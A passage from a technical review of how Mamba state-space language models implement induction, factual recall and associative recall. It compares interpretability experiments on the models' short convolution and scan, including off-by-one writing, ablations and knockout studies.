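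The two circuits also combine "A" and "B" in different places. In a transformer, the residual stream between the two layers records that "A" preceded "B". Mamba-130m first combines the two tokens inside layer 17, and the residual stream entering that layer at "B" holds little usable information about "A". As in the hand-built block, this makes the storing step hard to see from outside the layer.

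The comparison is qualitative. Wang and colleagues took the transformer circuit from earlier work and say they have not measured the similarity with automated tools. "The same algorithm" fairly describes the steps, but the circuits may still differ in capacity or fail on different inputs.

### Writing one token late

Wang and colleagues call the delay the "Off-by-One motif". They write in one sentence of their preprint that "A" and "B" merge at "B" itself, but this seems to be a slip, since in their measurements the merging happens at the next token.

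Wang and colleagues also saw the delay on IOI prompts with two names, such as one where Brandon and Mark go to a hospital and Mark then gives somebody a computer. The altered prompts changed both names. They replaced the convolved vector in each layer and at each position, and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Only replacements at the token immediately after a name changed this difference. This agrees with the name shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in layer 39 of mamba-370m, but it is weaker evidence about the convolution, because replacing the convolution's output cannot show whether the shift happened in that layer or an earlier one. Arora and colleagues found the same delay in most of the small Mamba models they trained on associative recall.

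Wang and colleagues say they don't know why the delay forms or what it is for. They note that the model could in theory write "B" without it. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer Mamba without gating, decay or nonlinearities. Their construction uses a convolution two tokens wide and, like the hand-built block described earlier, stores each value at the value's own position. With a large enough state and embedding, it solves MQAR perfectly.

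Koren and colleagues also trained such a linear model and multiplied its weight matrices together to see which tokens act as keys, values and queries. The trained model stored each value at its own position, as in the construction. But with a two-token convolution, a single layer cannot join the key and value at the next position, because the key is already out of range. The result therefore doesn't show that Mamba would still store values at their own positions if it could also store them later. Testing the same linear model with a four-token convolution would be more informative.

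The block's equations suggest some possible reasons for the delay, though what follows is reasoning and not an experimental finding. One can change the hand-built block so that it writes late, by giving it three groups of channels:

| Token | Key group (tap -2) | Value group (tap -1) | Query group (tap 0) | What the scan adds to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | empty | empty | "A" | nothing |
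| "2" | empty | "A" | "2" | nothing |
| "C" | "A" | "2" | "C" | row "2", column "A" |
| "3" | "2" | "C" | "3" | row "C", column "2" |
| "A" | "C" | "3" | "A" | row "3", column "C" |

At the last token, the query "A" selects column "A" and retrieves "2", as before. The delay has almost no effect on accuracy, because the model needs the pair "A 2" only when "A" comes back, which is at the earliest one token after "2". Even in "A 2 A", the pair is written in time, because the scan updates the state before reading from it. The exception is a token that repeats immediately, as in "A A", where the pair is written one step too late to predict a third "A".

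The late version uses more channels than the original block. In the original block, the value and the query are both the current token, so one group supplies both. In the late version, the value is the previous token, so the query needs its own group. With 1,536 channels per layer, mamba-130m probably has room for the extra group, but the need for it makes saving channels an unlikely reason for the delay.

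Writing one token after "B" may help because the write can then depend on what follows "B". *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) emphasises that each write depends on the input at a single position. At "B", that input contains nothing after "B", but one token later tap 0 also supplies the next token, which may show whether "B" was a complete word or the first piece of a longer one. The model could then make the write stronger or weaker.

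The patching results neither support nor exclude this. Replacing the input from the token after "B" had almost no effect, but that token was the same in both prompts, so the swap tested only whether its position already carried information about "A" or "B". A direct test would change the token after "B" and measure how strongly layer 17 stores the pair.

Alternatively, neither timing may have an advantage in training, and which one a model learns may be an accident. We would then expect on-time writes in some models, or a mixture of both timings within one model. The almost complete absence of an effect at "B" in mamba-130m makes a mixture there unlikely. Mamba-370m has the same delay, but this is limited evidence of a more general cause because the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same text. The small recall models of Arora and colleagues are better evidence,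 since they were trained separately on synthetic data.

### What disabling the convolution would add

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments removing heads from attention-only transformers show that induction heads support in-context learning. Wang and colleagues did not run a comparable test on mamba-130m, which would disable the convolution of layer 17 and measure how well the model still completes "A B ... A".

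A swap makes layer 17 store a wrong token, and the resulting fall in the logit of "B" shows how strongly the rest of the model responds to what this layer stores. It doesn't show what the model would do if layer 17 stored no pair at all. Induction might fail, or layers 12 and 20 might hold enough information for the model to complete the pattern, though less reliably. The published results also cover only the logit of "B", so they don't show how often the model's top prediction changed.

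Removing only what taps -1 and -2 contribute to the convolution in layer 17 would be a better test than setting the convolution's whole output to zero, which would also disable the scan. With tap 0 intact, the scan would still receive the current token. The induction experiments used only randomly generated prompts, so repeating this test on ordinary text would also show whether layer 17 matters for phrases that recur naturally.

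## Factual recall and answer retrieval in larger trained Mamba models

The name and induction circuits come from models with at most 370 million parameters. In models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, researchers have studied two other tasks. In factual recall, the model uses knowledge from training to complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In answer retrieval, it finds information in the prompt, such as the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

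Both tasks have a local part, such as joining "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one name, and a long-range part that brings the result to the last token. The evidence that the state does the long-range part is fairly good, but much less is known about the local part because most of the interventions disturb the convolution and the scan together.

### Tracing a fact through Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the original Mamba. They ran it on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompts with a different subject, such as Pelé, which changes the answer from "basketball" to "soccer". During the altered runs, they restored one activation at a time from the original run and measured what share of the original answer's probability returned, averaged over 400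 facts.

Restoring the residual stream worked at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. At the last token of the prompt, the recovered share jumped to 1 after layer 46, so the information about the subject had evidently reached that token by then.

Restoring the scan's output in ten neighbouring layers at a time had a strong effect only at the last token of the prompt. Attention layers in GPT models behave similarly. But this result can't be credited to the state alone, because the scan's output contains whatever the convolution contributed, and Sen Sharma and colleagues treat the two as one operation, "Conv + SSM", in most of their experiments.

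Another experiment restored the residual stream at one token but held the scan's outputs there at their altered values. At the last token of the subject, this removed a significant part of the recovery in the layers before about 27. Some of that loss may come from processing within the token, because the scan's output also depends on what tap 0 reads from the current token. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the scan brings in earlier tokens of the name.

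To track how information moves from one token to later ones, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the convolution's input at chosen tokens with its average over 10,000 tokens of text. They did this ten layers at a time for 700 facts and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

- Replacing the input at all subject tokens caused two separate drops, one in the early layers and one around layers 43 to 48.
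- Replacing it only at the subject's last token caused a drop around layers 20 and 21.
- Replacing it at the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.

One would expect the convolution to contribute to the early drop. Mamba's tokenizer splits "Eiffel Tower" into four pieces ("E", "iff", "el" and "Tower"), and a convolution with four working taps can combine all of them at "Tower". But the scan could combine them too, and the replacement also corrupts the scan's input. The later drop is consistent with the state carrying information to the end of the prompt, but the convolution could also help there in short prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", where "Jordan" is only about two tokens from the end.

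Sen Sharma and colleagues also inserted new facts by changing a single weight matrix. This worked best with the output projection, which comes after both the convolution and the scan. Edits to the main branch's input projection, which comes before both, carried over poorly to rephrased prompts when made in early layers. These edits show where one can change a fact, but they don't separate the convolution's role from the scan's either.

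### The leak through neighbouring tokens

In a transformer, a researcher can cut the connection between two tokens by setting one attention weight to zero. The scan allows something similar, because its output is a weighted sum of the convolved vectors. For one channel, leaving aside the direct path through D:

```
y_q     = M_(q,1) x'_1 + M_(q,2) x'_2 + ... + M_(q,q) x'_q
M_(q,k) = C_q · ( A_q A_(q-1) ... A_(k+1) ) B_k
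```

Setting M_(q,k) to zero stops the state from carrying x'_k to token q. But x'_k is the output of the convolution, and the input at token k also contributes to the next three convolved vectors:

| Convolved vector | Tap that reads token k | Cut by setting M_(q,k) to zero |
|---|---|---|
| x'_k | Tap 0 | Yes |
| x'_(k+1) | Tap -1 | No |
| x'_(k+2) | Tap -2 | No |
| x'_(k+3) | Tap -3 | No |

One cannot simply subtract token k's contribution from the other three vectors, because the model applies SiLU after summing over the taps. The convolved vector therefore doesn't split into separate contributions from each token.

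Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the simple cut first and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from token k when copying and recalling facts. Off-by-one writing would explain this well. If Mamba-2.8b does this, as the smaller models do, the simple cut removes only the copy that the model doesn't use. They didn't test this explanation, but the failed cut at least suggests that the convolution spreads usable information to neighbouring tokens in a model of this size.

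### Cutting only the state

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used the simple cut anyway and got results much like those from transformers. They tested the original Mamba and Mamba-2 in several sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the original Mamba block. The prompts were 672 unfinished factual statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the compared models completed correctly. The researchers zeroed the scan's connections from a group of tokens to the last token, in nine consecutive layers at a time.

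This intervention separates the two operations better than replacing the convolution's input does, because it leaves all convolutions and the scan's connections between other tokens intact. Cutting the scan's connections from the subject to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer in every model, most clearly in layers somewhat past the middle.

In "Beats Music is owned by", a four-token convolution at "by" can still read "Music" if each word is one token, and convolutions stacked over nine layers can in principle reach back 27 tokens. They evidently did not make up for the loss, so the drop is good evidence that the state itself carries information about the subject to the last token.

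Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels by how fast their state fades and cut the connections from the subject in only a third of them. Cutting them in the slowest-fading third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-fading third had little or none. We would expect this if the slow channels carry the subject across the sentence.

It is harder to tell from the cuts which token supplied the information. Endy and colleagues respond to the objection about the leak by noting that their method reproduces the patterns known from transformers. That makes the method useful, but the leak remains. With off-by-one writing, the state would receive "Music" at the token "is", which counts as part of the relation. Cutting the relation's connections would then remove some information about the subject that cutting the subject's connections would miss.

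GPT-2 reportedly depends on the relation tokens mainly in its very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depend on them in later layers. Mamba may read the relation late. But it may also store some subject information one token late, in which case cutting the relation tokens would remove that information too, and this could account for part of the difference. Cutting the first token after the subject separately from the rest of the relation would help to distinguish the two effects.

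They also cut the last token's connection to itself. In the formula above, this removes M_(q,q) x'_q, the scan's direct use of the newest convolved vector, which mixes the last token with up to three earlier ones. In the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the right answer first fell as the window moved to later layers and then rose sharply. When the cut was in the last nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The cut affects both the last token's own information and the convolution's mixture of its neighbours, so the result doesn't show which of them had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

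Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain the role of the convolution. They list the convolution among the "token-independent operations", although it mixes tokens.

### Gathering the text of an answer option

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a circuit in larger models in which the state itself may join tokens. They studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test answered with the letter A, B, C or D. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with Falcon-Mamba-7B and with Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama.

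The circuit has two steps. A "gather" head collects the tokens of each answer option at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head at the last token of the prompt retrieves the letter of the right option from these line breaks. In Mamba-2 a head is a group of channels, and in the original Mamba every channel counts as a head.

Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model, stopping just before its MMLU score collapsed. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the few heads that mattered most and set the outputs of all others to zero. They left the earlier layers intact. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent (guessing gives about 25).

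| Model | Both kinds kept | Only aggregate heads kept | Only gather heads kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.32 | 24.36 | 25.59 | 25.56 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.92 | 42.17 | 38.02 | 29.82 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.26 | 35.91 | 39.39 | 24.98 |

The paper's claim that removing either kind of head reduces accuracy to near guessing holds for Llama but not for the two Mamba models, which stay well above 25% with one kind left. The paper also attributes Falcon-Mamba's score to "just four" channels, although its table lists four in each of the two layers.

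Setting a channel's output to zero removes the effects of both its convolution and its state, so the accuracies above don't show how much each contributes. In a second experiment, Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could connect only tokens within the same option and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. They report that accuracy did not fall. This restriction applies to the scan's matrix and not to the convolution, which they never discuss.

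The distances suggest that the state does much of the gathering. In the option "B. Access Point", the letter is four tokens before the line break if the full stop and each word are one token. A four-token convolution at the line break reaches back only to the full stop, so within the gather layer only the scan can bring in the letter. But an earlier layer may have moved the letter closer, and the convolution still mixes neighbouring tokens before the scan collects them. A more direct test would block the scan's connections within each option but not the convolutions.

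This kind of joining also differs from what the convolution does in induction. A gather head sums tokens that the scan took in at different positions and writes the result into the residual stream, where later layers can use it. The line break then contains information about the whole option before the model retrieves anything, unlike in direct retrieval.

Arora and colleagues found direct retrieval in small models trained on synthetic recall. Bick and colleagues note this conflict and attribute it to the difference between shallow models on artificial tasks and pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks. The length of the items may also matter, because a key and its adjacent value fit within one convolution window, while an answer option often doesn't.

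Another experiment used a version of Llamba built by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original layer 17, which contains the aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one of that layer's heads raised it to 44%. Restoring any other layer, including layer 16, where the gathering takes place, brought no comparable gain. This model's weakness therefore seems to be in reading from distant line breaks rather than in combining the tokens within an option.

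### What each intervention can establish

These experiments intervene at different points of the block, and the same drop in accuracy means something different in each case.

| Intervention | Convolution | Scan | What a drop shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the convolution's input at a token | Disturbed at up to four tokens | Disturbed through its input | The layer needs that token's signal |
| Set a channel's output to zero | Loses its effect | Loses its effect | The model needs that channel |
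| Replace one tap's term at one token | One term changed | Receives the changed input | Relevant information enters through that tap |
| Zero entries of the scan's matrix | Intact | Chosen connections cut | The state carries relevant information between those tokens |

Zero ablation is the least precise of the methods. If a researcher sets the whole convolved vector to zero in the original Mamba, B_t and C_t also become zero. This removes the layer's entire output at that token, so a large drop in performance would not isolate the convolution's effect. Removing only the terms of the taps that read earlier tokens, as in the test suggested for layer 17 of mamba-130m, is more informative.

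Even then, zero may be an unusual value for a tap's term. Suppose tap -1 adds 3 to some channel regardless of the previous token. Setting its term to zero shifts the channel by 3 and may disrupt the model, although the tap carries no information about the previous token. Replacing the term with its average would avoid this shift, but averages can be unusual values too, especially when they are substituted in ten layers at once.

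Resample ablation would change nothing in this example, which correctly shows that the tap doesn't distinguish the two previous tokens but doesn't show whether the model needs the constant 3. The method's precision also depends on where the researcher makes the swap. Swapping the convolution's input or the scan's output mixes the effects of the two operations, whereas swapping a single tap's term, as in the experiment on layer 39 of mamba-370m, identifies the route into the scan.

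One could separate the tap's effect on the stored content from its effect on Δ, B and C by freezing these coefficients at their original values and changing the tap's term. The scan would then be linear in x'_t, so any remaining change would come only from the stored content. Repeating the test with one coefficient unfrozen would measure how the convolution influences where or how strongly the scan writes. Sen Sharma, Endy and Bick and their colleagues did not run these tests on their larger models.

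Interventions further downstream also make it hard to separate the convolution's effect from the recurrence's. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disturbed parts of the scan's activations in the smaller mamba-130m. Perplexity rose from 40.21 to 231.09 on prompts about capitals and from 35.22 to 51.46 on prompts about continents. They conclude that the recurrence strongly influences factual prediction. This is plausible, but the activations they changed also contain information from the convolution.

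### Different heads with the same effect

Even a clean ablation can make a circuit look more specific than it is. Jiang and Zhang (2026) show this in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* for what they call the state sink, in which some heads have a particularly large step size Δ at boundary tokens, such as a line break or the marker that opens a text. They zeroed the outputs of the Mamba-2 heads that do this at the opening marker and measured the rise in loss on the next eight tokens.

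Removing these heads from the 2.7-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than removing equally many random heads did. (A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.) Removing a second set, chosen for high overall activation, raised it by 2.40 nats, although the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Those 13 heads don't explain the whole effect, because removing only the rest of the first set still raised the loss by 0.82 nats. Removing only the rest of the second set had no clear effect. Both remainders mattered for predicting line breaks.

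The effect also depended heavily on the point of intervention. Jiang and Zhang had chosen the first set of heads by the input-dependent part of Δ, but changing that signal moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats in the two larger Mamba-2 models. Suppressing the outputs of the same heads moved it by about 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The signal that identifies a component may therefore not be the main way it affects the answer.

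Another test measured whether the models could retrieve a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. Removing the boundary heads from Mamba-2 reduced the successes from 30 out of 30 to none, while removing other heads with large Δ values did no harm. In the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, removing the boundary channels also left no successes, but so did removing the other channels with large Δ values. Falcon-Mamba has the same type of block as the original Mamba. Bick and colleagues found that eight channels in its two critical layers are enough for 52% on MMLU, but a different set of channels might do as well.

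## Associative recall in small models trained from scratch

Researchers can retrain small models on synthetic tasks to test shorter convolutions. Doing this for a model with billions of parameters would be very expensive, so the studies of larger Mambas had to use each model as it was. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained several architectures on associative recall and looked for the tokens through which the answer passes. They also retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions and with none. They first concluded that Mamba does not associate a key with its value until the query arrives, but revised this after intervening inside the Mamba block.

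### The task and the models

Each document has 32 key-value pairs, then a divider token, then one of the keys as the query. The possible keys and values together make up a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. A model that stored the document's values but not which key each belonged to could only pick one of the 32 at random, and would be right about 3% of the time.

Arora and colleagues trained each model for 16 passes over 100,032 documents and tested it on 320 others. Only the answer to the query counted towards the training loss. The models had two layers, numbered 0 and 1, and a residual stream 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 numbers wide. For every architecture and width, the researchers tried learning rates (the size of the training steps) from 0.00003 to 0.03 and kept the most accurate model, which reduces the risk of blaming an architecture for a badly chosen learning rate.

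Mamba had its usual four-token convolution, and the attention model had one head per layer. The other models included H3 and Hyena, which mixes distant tokens with very long convolutions. The most useful comparison is with Based, which uses a different operation in each of its two layers. Layer 0 is a convolution three tokens wide, and layer 1 is linear attention, a variant of attention that keeps a fixed-size state, as Mamba does.

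### Corrupting a key and restoring it

To find where the answer passes, Arora and colleagues used the corrupt-and-restore test described earlier. After corrupting a key, they restored the original activation at one place and calculated

```
score = (p_restored - p_corrupted) / (p_original - p_corrupted)
```

where p is the probability of the right answer. For example, if corruption lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.7, the score is 0.75. They discarded models in which the corruption lowered p by 0.01 or less, because the score would be mostly noise.

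The main test restored the input to layer 1, which is the residual stream after layer 0 has added its output. Where the restoration works depends on what layer 0 has done with the key:

| Token where restoring works | What layer 0 has done | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Left the information about the key where it was | Direct retrieval in layer 1 |
| Value | Brought information about the key to the value | Induction |
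| Query | Already retrieved the answer | Direct retrieval in layer 0 |

The test treats each layer as a unit, so a high score at the query shows that layer 0 has finished the recall by then, but not how.

### Mamba's apparent direct retrieval

Attention solved the task perfectly from width 32 upwards, and Based came close. Mamba did much better than Hyena and H3, which failed. H3's original paper, however, reported near-perfect recall.

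| Architecture | Accuracy, two layers | Accuracy, one layer | Where restoring works (two layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | Fails | Value |
| Based | 99.06% | Fails | Value |
| Mamba | 91.25% | 96.25% | Query |
| Hyena | 29.69% | 31.56% | Query |

(Based's two-layer figure is its best at any width. The other percentages are for width 256.)

The revised paper reports the average probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. At width 256, the average was 90.3% for Mamba and 100% for attention. The revision adds DeltaNet, another recurrent architecture, which also came close to attention.

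In nearly all the attention models, restoring layer 1's input at the value recovered the answer completely, as expected from a previous-token head followed by an induction head. In the best Mamba models, almost all the recovery came from restoring it at the query. In less accurate models, recovery came from both the query and the key, so some of their recall happened only in layer 1.

Arora and colleagues called Mamba's solution inefficient because, according to theoretical work they cited, direct retrieval runs out of capacity sooner than induction as the task grows.

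### Shrinking the kernel

Arora and colleagues measured the convolution's contribution by training Mamba with kernels of four, three, two and one tokens, and with no convolution. Mamba learned associative recall with kernels of two or more tokens, but failed to learn it with a one-token kernel or without the convolution.

The one-token kernel is a useful control because it still multiplies each channel of the current token by a learned weight and lacks only the taps that read earlier tokens. Mamba therefore needs tap -1 here, not just an extra set of weights before the scan.

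Attention fails in a similar way without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. At width 256, removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 5.62%, not far above the 3% expected from picking one of the document's values at random. Such a model may find the values but can hardly match them to the keys they followed. Tap -1 gives Mamba the information about order that attention gets from position embeddings.

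These Mambas were trained without the missing taps, so they could have learned another solution, such as the two-block one described earlier. They did not learn one on this task, but Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) report a contrary result on MQAR in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*.

The Based model also depends on its short convolution. It did much worse with a one-token kernel, and when Arora and colleagues replaced the short convolution with one spanning the entire sequence. But a short convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena failed even with a three-token one. The model also needs a long-range memory that can keep 32 pairs distinct.

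The kernel experiment suggests that Mamba joins each key to its value before the query arrives, at a place the test on whole layers cannot examine. A model that stored keys and values separately and matched them only at the query would have no obvious use for tap -1.

### Inside the Mamba block

The first version of the paper contains no interventions inside the block. Mamba runs its scan in code optimised for GPUs, and the usual tools for swapping activations cannot reach the intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues listed this as a limitation.

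Interventions inside the block, added for the revised version, showed that the convolution in layer 0 moves information about each key to a later token. This token was the next key in nine of the trained models and the value in only one. In "A 2 C 3", for example, the convolution usually moves information about "A" to the position of "C". The pretrained models showed the same off-by-one writing.

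The intervention shows that the convolved vector at "C" contains the key, "A", and the block's equations imply that it also contains the value, "2". The scan writes from a single convolved vector at each token, so information about "A" in the vector at "C" can help the model retrieve "2" only if that vector also contains "2". Tap -2 supplies "A" and tap -1 supplies "2", as in layer 17 of mamba-130m.

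The earlier test could not have detected this because, as in the hand-built block, the stored pair stays inside the layer until the query.

With a two-token kernel, a single layer can combine a key and its value only at the value's position. Mamba still learns recall with this kernel, so the task doesn't require writing the pair at a later position, although models with wider kernels tend to do so.

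### The change between versions

Arora and colleagues posted the first version on 21 May 2025, a second with the same conclusions on 7 June 2025, and the revised third on 30 January 2026. Citations of the paper for Mamba's mechanism should therefore specify the version.

The abstract of the paper's first version already states that the state-space models compute the associations "only at the last state", and that only Mamba succeeds, because of its short convolution. The body also concludes that short convolutions are responsible for association. But it describes Mamba's method as a one-layer mechanism without induction's intermediate storing step, and it doesn't explain how the convolution fits into this mechanism.

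The third version says more cautiously that the state-space models "seem to" compute the associations at the last state. It also reports that Mamba does implement induction, "not via the SSM, but instead via short convolutions". The revision changed the account of when and where Mamba joins the pair, but the first version already treated the convolution as important.

"Direct retrieval" still correctly describes what the two-layer test measures, but it was a mistake to infer from this that Mamba had no storing step.

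### Whether this counts as induction

Whether Mamba performs induction depends on the definition. The first version defines induction as storing the association at the value before retrieving it. Most of the Mamba models don't literally meet this definition, because they store the pair at the next key. If induction means storing which value followed which key and looking it up later, the storage position hardly matters, and Mamba's method qualifies.

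The wording "not via the SSM" is harder to defend. A four-token convolution at the query covers the divider and the last pair, and two stacked convolutions cover seven tokens, enough for one more complete pair. The other 30 pairs fall outside this window, so a model that answers 91% of the queries must carry most pairs to the query in its SSM state. The convolution acts as the previous-token head, while the scan stores the pair and acts as the induction head.

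Based shows how much the label depends on layer boundaries. Like Mamba, it joins neighbouring tokens with a short convolution and looks them up in a fixed-size state, but its convolution is a separate layer. The joined pair passes through the residual stream on its way to layer 1, so restoring the stream at the value's position works, and the test labels the mechanism induction. Mamba performs a similar pair of operations inside one block, and the same test labels its mechanism direct retrieval.

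The lookup has had less direct study in these models than the joining. The best evidence that a Mamba state can work as a table of pairs comes from Koren and colleagues, who decoded the state of their simplified linear model. Unlike the table in the hand-worked example, this state has far fewer rows and columns than there are tokens in the vocabulary, and its numbers look random. When they used the model's weights to project the state back to the size of the vocabulary, the pattern of pairs approximately reappeared. They compare the state to a hash table, which stores items under compressed versions of their keys.

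Decoding the state of one of Arora and colleagues' Mamba models in a similar way would show whether it holds the same kind of table. The pairs would probably enter the table one token later.

### One layer is enough

If layer 0 can join, store and retrieve a pair, a single-layer Mamba should be able to do the task. Arora and colleagues trained one, and at width 256 it reached 96.25%, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. One-layer attention and Based models failed because they need two layers for induction.

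This supports the revised account without any intervention on activations. Together with the kernel experiment, it shows that a single block can perform associative recall as long as it has tap -1.

It is less clear that one layer is better than two. On 320 test documents, the difference amounts to 16 answers, and each figure comes from the best model in a sweep. A formula from Koren and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect. It estimates the accuracy of a linear one-layer Mamba on single-query recall as

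```
accuracy ≈ Φ( sqrt( N D / (n + N) ) - sqrt( 2 ln V ) )
```

where D is the width of the model, N the state numbers per channel, n the number of pairs and V the size of the vocabulary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term grows with the size of the state, and the second reflects the number of symbols that the model could confuse with the answer.

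For 32 pairs, 8,192 symbols and Mamba's usual N of 16, the formula gives about 65% at width 64, 99% at width 128 and almost 100% at width 256. Koren and colleagues found that full Mamba models do somewhat better than linear ones. One layer of width 256 should have ample room for all 32 pairs, so the errors of both models probably come from imperfect training rather than a lack of memory. If so, a second layer adds little and may make training harder.

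Mamba did about as well with three layers as with two, apart from a sharp drop at width 32 that Arora and colleagues say may have been a failure of training. To find which layer delivers the answer, they restored each layer's output at the query. The answer usually came from layer 0, in some models from the last layer, and never from the middle one. In Koren and colleagues' theory, extra layers add capacity in the same way as a larger state. A Mamba that does its recall in one layer would not get this benefit.

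### Associative Treecall

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, which suits a short convolution well. Natural language is less regular. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", the sentence "The chicken was eaten by" should end with "John", and other words could come between the name and the food.

Arora and colleagues designed *Associative Treecall* (ATR) to test this. A random grammar generates each document as a tree, by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a short sequence of others. The last symbol of each sequence is the parent of the rest. Suppose that one rule produces "X q p" and another turns X into "r s t". The document is then

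```
r s t q p
```

The parent of "r" and "s" is "t", and the parent of "t" and "q" is "p". The query is one symbol, and the answer is its parent. So "s" is next to its answer, while another symbol separates "r" from its answer. The distance grows when the symbols in between expand into sequences of their own.

The researchers limited sequences to 5 or 10 symbols and used vocabularies of 20 or 8,192 symbols. With sequences of up to 10 symbols and the small vocabulary, Mamba scored 92.19% at width 256, against 80.94% for attention. With the large vocabulary, attention was slightly ahead in models up to width 64.

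Restoring activations again showed induction in Attention and Based, and direct retrieval in Mamba. With the large vocabulary, Mamba's retrieval tended to happen in layer 1.

High accuracy on ATR doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to associate keys and values at arbitrary distances, because many answers are close to their queries. In a sequence of five symbols that expand no further, the first four are one to four tokens before their parent, the fifth. A four-token convolution at the parent covers the nearest three.

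A model can also learn the grammar, because all documents come from the same grammar and some symbols are more likely to be parents than others. One-layer attention, which cannot do ordinary associative recall, scored 74.69% on the easiest version of ATR.

To see how much the models rely on such regularities, Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible query-answer combinations from training. At width 256, attention scored 95.62% on familiar combinations but only 68.12% on withheld ones. The best Mamba reached 65.00%, which the paper labels as accuracy on familiar combinations but which, judging from the context, is probably its accuracy on withheld ones. Compared with the other architectures, Mamba had unusually high accuracy on familiar combinations relative to its accuracy on withheld ones, which suggests that it memorised more, although it also correctly answered many queries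 that it could not have memorised.

### Treecall without the convolution

In the revised paper, Arora and colleagues also trained Mamba without its convolutions on ATR, and it still reached 93.4% at width 256. Interventions showed that the model had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like that of attention, rather than relying on knowledge of the grammar. Layer 0 brings information about the key to the value, and layer 1 uses it to find the answer.

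Without convolutions, only the scan can move information between tokens. The scan in layer 0 must therefore do what a previous-token head or a convolution does in other models, even though the distance between key and value varies. The gather heads in larger models, which collect the text of an answer option at a line break, may be a related case.

A two-layer Mamba without convolutions can evidently represent induction, so its failure on ordinary associative recall doesn't mean the architecture rules induction out. Training finds the two-layer solution on ATR but did not find it on ordinary recall. With a convolution, Mamba joins the pair there and needs only one layer.

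Arora and colleagues' results don't settle why a Mamba without convolutions does better on ATR than on ordinary recall. One possible reason is that ATR rewards partial progress, since a model can start by learning which parents are common and improve from there. In ordinary recall the pairs are random, so a model can narrow its guess to the values in the document but gains almost nothing more until it can both store a pair and look it up. Training a Mamba without convolutions on ATR first and then on ordinary recall would test this explanation. If it learned the second task, the original failure would be a problem of training and not of what the scan can do.

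## Associative recall with the convolution removed: a conflicting result

Arora and colleagues found that Mamba does not learn associative recall without tap -1. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, however, Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto report that their one-layer Mamba scores 99% on MQAR with its convolution and 98% without it. If both results are right, whether Mamba needs the convolution depends on something in the task or the training. The two papers give enough detail to rule out some explanations, but not to identify the right one.

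### A narrow band of learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto mainly wanted to know whether recurrent models do worse than transformers at recall because they cannot represent a solution or because training doesn't find one. They trained more than 3,000 models on MQAR and on a copying task, in which the model repeats a string after a delimiter.

On MQAR, attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most of them and almost perfectly within a narrow band, which a coarse search can miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do.

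Copying showed the same narrow band, and accuracy also depended on the model's depth and width. A Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the layers to 24 raised the score to 16%, while keeping 12 layers and increasing the width to 1,408 raised it to 100%. Both larger models had 150 million parameters.

Given these results, a single failure of Mamba is weak evidence about what the architecture can do, with or without the convolution. But Okpekpe and Orvieto published learning-rate curves only for complete Mamba models, and they report just one score for the version without a convolution. They therefore don't show that careful tuning made that version succeed.

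### Where attention needs the previous token

The 98% comes from a set of ablations on one-layer models:

| One-layer model | MQAR accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
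| Mamba without gating | 98% |
| Scan alone, followed by an MLP | 98% |

(An MLP is the feed-forward network that follows attention in each transformer layer.) The last row apparently has no convolution either, which would make it a second success without one.

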